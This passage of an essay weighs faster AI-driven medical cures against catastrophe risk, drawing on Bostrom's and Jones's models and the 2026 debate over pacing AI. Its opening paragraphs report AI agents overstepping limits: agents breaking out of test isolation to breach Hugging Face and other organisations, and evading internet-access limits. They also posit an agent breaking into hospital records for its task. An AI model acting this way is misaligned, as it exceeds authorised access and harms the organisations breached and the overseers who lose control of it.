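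The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss because they affected real organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had joined the attack. OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely source until a week after the attack ended. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after another agent got around limits on its internet access. It later shelved a model that, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

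The evidence that these events happened is strong, since the companies admitted them against their own interest and METR examined the largest. The events show that developers could not reliably confine their agents or quickly notice when the agents got out. They do not show that the agents wanted to escape human control, and METR thought the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. Several of the breaches also happened in hacking tests, where agents are more likely to attack something than in a biology laboratory.

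An AI agent could cause harm even without seeking power. For example, one searching for drug targets might break into a hospital's records because they would help with its task.

### Safeguards and access for vetted researchers

Governments and companies have options between releasing powerful systems to everyone and not building them. The most common is a classifier, a separate program that checks conversations and blocks dangerous answers about biology. Anthropic researchers reported in early 2025 that their classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by only 0.38 percentage points, but increased the computing power needed by about 24%.

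Biologists may be refused far more often than that average. If 1% of requests concerned biology and these accounted for all the additional refusals, the classifiers would block 38% of biology requests. The true figure is probably far lower, but because an average can hide such differences, companies should publish refusal rates for working scientists as well as for all users.

Companies can reduce this problem by giving vetted researchers a less restricted version. OpenAI announced such a programme in August 2025 for selected customers in the life sciences and biodefence. Aguirre also favours access limits and legal liability for developers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. Large drug companies and famous universities would find it easiest to qualify. A small laboratory in a poorer country might wait months for approval, or never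 apply.

Vetting can also fail. Amodei mentions Bruce Ivins, a US government biodefence researcher who appears to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Ivins would have passed almost any check of his credentials. So a company would still need to monitor approved users, some of whom would object because their research is confidential.

Such controls work only while a company keeps the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can usually remove its safeguards, which is why Keep The Future Human calls for strict limits on what developers may release. Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data instead. The makers of Evo 2, a narrow model that analyses and designs DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. This made the model less useful to attackers, but also to scientists who study those viruses.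 Companies that make DNA to order can add another barrier by checking customers and the sequences they order.

Laboratories would need other measures to keep an agent within its authorised scope. They can give it access only to the data and equipment it needs, and require a person to approve any order or experiment. These approvals would take up some of the time the agent saved. Aguirre would like developers to prove mathematically that people can always shut a system down, but he acknowledges that such proofs currently work only for short programs and simple properties.

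Biological safeguards should hinder most cancer research very little, because reading scans or designing a drug against a tumour protein does not require knowing how to make a dangerous virus. The main exceptions are treatments that use viruses. Doctors often use modified viruses to reprogramme a patient's immune cells against blood cancers, and researchers are testing others that infect and destroy tumours. Vetted access would help scientists in these fields most, because crude filters are most likely to block their work.

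## Weighing earlier cures against the risks of faster AI development

If AI will prevent millions of deaths, slowing its development means more patients will suffer or die before new treatments reach them. But a slower pace could also lower the chance of a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic or AI systems that people can't stop. Whether slowing down would do more good than harm depends on how large the medical gains are, how dangerous AI is, and whether developers would use the extra time to make it safer.

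### The cost-of-delay argument

In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that preventable deaths caused this way are "a form of murder". Amodei makes a milder version of this argument. Business Today reported that he told investors in November he hoped fewer families would "miss a cure by just a few years".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the dangers of AI widely known, has developed the argument in the most detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by pointing out that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, might cure all diseases and even reverse ageing. Bostrom compares building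 it to a risky operation for a patient who will otherwise die of severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which other writers have used.

This argument corrects a bias. When a new technology kills people, everyone can see who is responsible, but nobody can name the patients who died because a drug came a year late. A fair comparison has to count those deaths too.

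### How much safety would justify a year's delay

Suppose AI would eventually halve the world's cancer deaths, which are about 10 million a year. If that happens a year later than it could have, about 5 million more people die. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill 8.2 billion. If a year's delay lowers the probability of such a catastrophe by Δp, it saves more lives on average than it costs when

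8.2 billion × Δp > 5 million

so Δp has to be more than about 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points.

The same calculation applies to other medical gains. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. The World Health Organization attributes about 4.4 million deaths a year to injuries, which leaves roughly 57 million from disease.

| What AI would achieve | Deaths caused by a year's delay | Reduction in risk that justifies it |
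| --- | --- | --- |
| A 20% chance of halving cancer deaths | 1 million | 0.01 points |
| Halving cancer deaths | 5 million | 0.06 points |
| Halving deaths from all diseases | 29 million | 0.35 points |
| Ending deaths from all diseases | 57 million | 0.70 points |

Counting years of life instead of deaths makes delay look better, because most people who die of cancer are old. If a cured patient lived another 15 years on average, a year's delay would mean losing 75 million years of life. Bostrom estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left, so a catastrophe that killed everyone would mean losing 328 billion. The reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay therefore falls to about 0.02 percentage points. This advantage disappears if AI also stops ageing, because old patients would then lose as many years as everyone else.

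If a catastrophe would kill fewer people, a delay has to reduce its risk by more to be worthwhile. For one that killed a tenth of humanity, which is closer to what many people fear from an engineered virus, delaying the cancer gains by a year would have to lower the probability by 0.6 percentage points.

Nobody can measure a change of 0.06 percentage points in the risk of something that has never happened. The calculation is more useful for showing how much the answer depends on the total risk. If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay in curing cancer is justified if it removes about one-eightieth of that risk, and a year's delay in ending all disease is justified if it removes about a seventh. If the chance is only 0.1%, the delay would have to remove three-fifths of the risk to justify the additional cancer deaths, and even removing all of it would not justify postponing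 an end to all disease. Disagreements about slowing AI therefore usually come from different views of how dangerous it is, more than from different views about medicine.

### Whether a slowdown would really delay the cures

These figures hold only if the cures come, and the evidence from phase II trials is weak so far. They also hold only if a one-year delay in developing more capable AI would delay every medical gain by a year. That is unlikely, because researchers could go on using existing models, and companies could keep improving narrow tools for reading scans or designing molecules.

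A one-year slowdown in AI could also delay cures by less than a year, since new drugs have to wait for trials. Suppose existing AI has already proposed enough drugs to fill the available trial places for the next two years. The slowdown would then delay few patients' treatment, unless the newer models would have chosen much better drugs. Bostrom himself expects that AI just short of superintelligence would not reduce death rates quickly, because trials are slow.

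If half the expected cancer gains depended on more capable models, a year's slowdown would lead to 2.5 million extra deaths instead of 5 million. A slowdown could still harm medicine indirectly if investors lost interest in AI drug companies, or if a badly written law restricted narrow medical software along with the systems it was meant to control.

Progress with narrow AI would also weaken the case for hurrying towards superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that within five years, ordinary medicine can slow age-related decline by 90%. Most people could then wait 50 years for safer AI with about the same risk of dying as they now face over ten years.

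### Whether a slowdown would make AI safer

Extra time helps only if people use it well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He thinks current models are capable enough for this research to be very productive. That is plausible, though his company has kept building models throughout.

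A slowdown could also backfire. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including work moving to military programmes, rules that add paperwork without adding safety, and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. Computer chips would also keep improving during a pause, so AI might advance more suddenly once the pause ended. If a pause were equally likely to lower or raise the risk by one percentage point, it would make nobody safer on average, and people would still die because cures came later.

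The most common objection to slowing down is that others would go ahead. If one company stopped and its rivals didn't, the rivals would presumably deliver most of the cures, so little medical progress would be lost. Safety would also improve little, or even worsen if the rivals were less careful. A shared slowdown could delay medical progress much more but also improve safety much more, which is why so much of the argument is about China. Amodei wants limits on sales of advanced chips to China so that the United States and its allies can slow down without losing their lead, according to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

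### Why longer lives raise the risk people would accept

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. In the main model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society can adopt a powerful AI that carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. If nothing goes wrong, income per person grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The highest acceptable risk is

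δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

where U is the total wellbeing that people can expect. If AI would raise U by a third, for example, the highest acceptable risk is 25%.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ. When γ is close to 1, doubling a person's income adds about the same wellbeing however rich they already are. When γ is 2 or 3, rich people gain very little from more money. Jones calculated the cutoffs for growth alone and for growth with AI that halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year.

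| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 3, even infinite income would justify a risk of only 2.6%, because money can add only so much to a life. Longer lives do not lose their value in this way, and they are "in the same units" as the risk, as Jones puts it, since both are about how likely people are to die. Jones made the point more starkly, saying "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I.", in a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

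Most of the increase in the cutoff comes from longer lives. The model discounts future years by 1% a year, in addition to a 1% annual death rate. A person's remaining life is therefore worth 1 / (1% + 1%) = 50 years without AI, and 1 / (1% + 0.5%) = 67 years if AI halves the death rate. Since 50 is about 25% less than 67, people would accept a risk of up to 25% for the longer lives alone.

However, halving the death rate would take far more than curing cancer. In the model, it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Cancer causes about 16% of the world's deaths, so halving cancer deaths would lower the death rate from 1% to about 0.92%. By the same calculation, that reduction would justify a risk of about 4%. People would rationally accept a 25% risk only if AI came close to defeating disease and ageing in general.

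Jones's cutoffs compare using AI with never using it, so they do not show how much risk is worth taking to get it a year sooner. He acknowledges that waiting may be best if the risk can be lowered first. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of the model, added the option of pausing. Houlden later found that an error in his program had made it miss some of the best solutions, and the corrected version favoured a pause in cases where the original had not.

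The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each individual faces the same risk in both cases, but many people think extinction is much worse because nobody would be left to recover or have children.

Jones does not conclude that developers should hurry. American regulators generally value preventing one death at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on lowering AI's existential risk would be justified in most of the cases it considers. If that spending made AI safer without slowing its development, patients would not have to wait longer for cures.

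### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that success would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

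so any risk below about 97% is worth taking.

Nearly all of that result comes from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If it eliminated only cancer, it might add about three years, because people saved from cancer eventually die of other diseases, and the highest acceptable risk would be 7%. Giving less weight to distant years also lowers the highest acceptable risk, from 97% to about 44% at Bostrom's middle discount rate of 3% a year.

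A plan can also raise the average number of remaining years of life and still be unacceptable. A plan that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for another 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Bostrom does not recommend such a plan, and his later models account for people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have.

Those models ask when to launch. They assume that the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks by a steady proportion as safety research advances, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. In the basic version, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

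p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the speed at which the risk shrinks. A high death rate makes waiting expensive, and rapid safety progress makes it worthwhile. If the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the best choice with Bostrom's figures is to wait about eight months, until it is just under 19%.

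However, his choice of death rate overstates the harm of waiting. He sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years but would mean 205 million deaths a year. The true figure is 62 million, or about 0.76% of the population, because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. With the true rate, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 6%, which takes roughly a decade instead of eight months. The wait would be somewhat shorter if the model included the rise in the death rate among people alive now as they age.

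Bostrom would answer that safety research is unlikely to keep advancing at a steady pace for ten years. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they release it widely, when researchers can finally test the system itself. In his more detailed models, the best plan is usually to pause at that point for a few months or years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also shows that letting the release date depend on safety tests is better than fixing it in advance, provided the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

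In the online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said the paper's calculation was "technically correct" but left out almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to use it to argue for faster AI development anyway. Bostrom replied that he was exploring one part of the question and did not claim to settle all of it.

### Whether future generations count

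This part of Bostrom's analysis covers only people who are already alive. In his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*, he counted everyone who might ever live and reached a very different conclusion. He argued that if humanity could eventually settle other star systems, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The effect is similar even if the future population is much smaller. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for another million years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would then end 8.2 billion lives and prevent another 100 trillion. A year's delay that led to 5 million deaths would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.000005 percentage points. That threshold is about 12,000 times lower than the one that counts only existing people.

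Jones's results seem to contradict this. When he gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk rises to about 90% if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation would also live longer. But his model assumes that people who decline the technology can't adopt it later. If they can get the same cures after waiting, a delay does almost no harm to future generations, whereas extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

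Many philosophers deny that failing to create a person is as bad as a death, since nobody exists to suffer the loss. On that view, existing people matter most, and a long delay is very hard to justify. If AI would end all disease, about 1.7 billion people would die during a 30-year wait, and the wait would have to lower the risk by 21 percentage points to make up for those deaths. If future people are counted, a reduction of less than 0.002 points would be enough.

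The choice between these views matters much less for a delay of a year or two. Someone who cares only about existing people and expects AI to end all disease should also favour a one-year delay if they think a year of safety work would lower the risk by more than 0.7 points.

### The debate over pacing in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei repeated his forecast of cures but also called for AI companies to slow down. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he thought that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

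Amodei can promise cures and ask for a delay without contradicting himself. The Los Angeles Times describes Anthropic as full of contradictions because it warns of catastrophe while building the technology that could cause one. If AI would end all disease, a two-year delay would mean up to 114 million more deaths from disease, and it would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 1.4 percentage points to be justified. Someone who put that risk at 5% and thought two years of work would halve it should accept the delay, since the risk would fall by 2.5 points.

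It is harder to see why Amodei would slow AI development but not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the benefits and the possibility of safety more than he argues for them. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every country. His answer would show how much of his opposition to a pause comes from the hope of cures and how much from fear of China.

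Other critics think the proposed slowdown is far too small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. A ten-year delay would mean 50 million more deaths if AI would otherwise have halved cancer deaths, and 570 million more if it would have ended all disease. To justify the larger number of deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by about seven percentage points, so Lifland's plan makes sense only for people who think the danger is severe.

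The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to both Bostrom and Amodei. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) criticizes Anthropic's first concrete limit on itself, which is to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making future models more capable. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks the only safe response is to stop the car.

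The 14-day limit would do patients very little harm. It doesn't apply to medical research, so biologists could use the new model at once if Anthropic let them. If it did delay all medical progress by two weeks, about 190,000 more people would die, assuming AI halves cancer deaths, but lowering the risk by 0.002 percentage points would still justify the delay. The safety benefit is probably small as well. Häggström supposes it might take six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, and six waiting periods add up to only 84 days.

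Amodei's comparison with driving also suggests a mild slowdown. He told CNBC that AI companies used to drive at 60 miles an hour, could now drive at 200, and should perhaps drive at 90. That would still be 50% faster than before. According to the Los Angeles Times, METR recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, so halving its speed would only return it to last year's pace.

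The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September proposal, but the American and Chinese responses were hostile. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Both objections concerned national power and did not depend on how many patients AI might save.

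### Who bears the risk, and who has agreed to it

The break-even figures are averages, and individual interests differ enormously. A year's delay is in a person's own interest if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than their chance of dying that year from something AI would have cured. A healthy ten-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a given year, so a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough. More than half of people with advanced pancreatic cancer die within a year, so if a cure were that close, no realistic improvement in safety would make the delay in their interest.

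Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier AI launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He thinks governments that give priority to the worst-off should therefore move faster. For poor people, the argument depends on whether they would get the treatments. A catastrophe would reach poor countries at once, but the cures might spread as slowly as the hepatitis C drugs did.

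The people who decide how fast to develop AI also have unusual incentives. Amodei's wealth rose from just over $14 billion before the share sale to $22.7 billion on the first day of trading, though he has pledged to give most of it away. Developers will receive a large share of the profits if AI goes well, but nearly all of those killed if it goes badly will be other people. Even a developer who cared only about staying alive might take too much risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish people should accept larger gambles than is best for humanity, since they gain only from what happens in their own lifetimes.

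Bostrom's comparison with surgery fails on consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, and nobody may give that permission for every other patient in the hospital. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

Defenders of speed can answer that cancer patients have not agreed to a delay either. Still, under medical ethics, exposing people to a new danger is generally worse than failing to rescue them as soon as possible. A doctor may not give one patient a dangerous drug without permission, even to learn how to save five others. But the distinction is not absolute, since governments allow roads and power stations that will certainly kill some people who never agreed to them.

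Unanimous consent from 8.2 billion people is impossible, so the realistic alternative is for elected governments to decide. Amodei accepts that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and argues that pacing AI development would leave more time for public debate. But nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, whose decisions matter most, and would have little influence over either government.

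Jones suggests that governments could tax the chips used for AI, to make developers pay for some of the risk they create for everyone else, and spend the money on safety research. He thinks $100 billion a year, or about a third of 1% of GDP, would be easy to justify in the United States. However, the tax would also raise computing costs for laboratories looking for cures.
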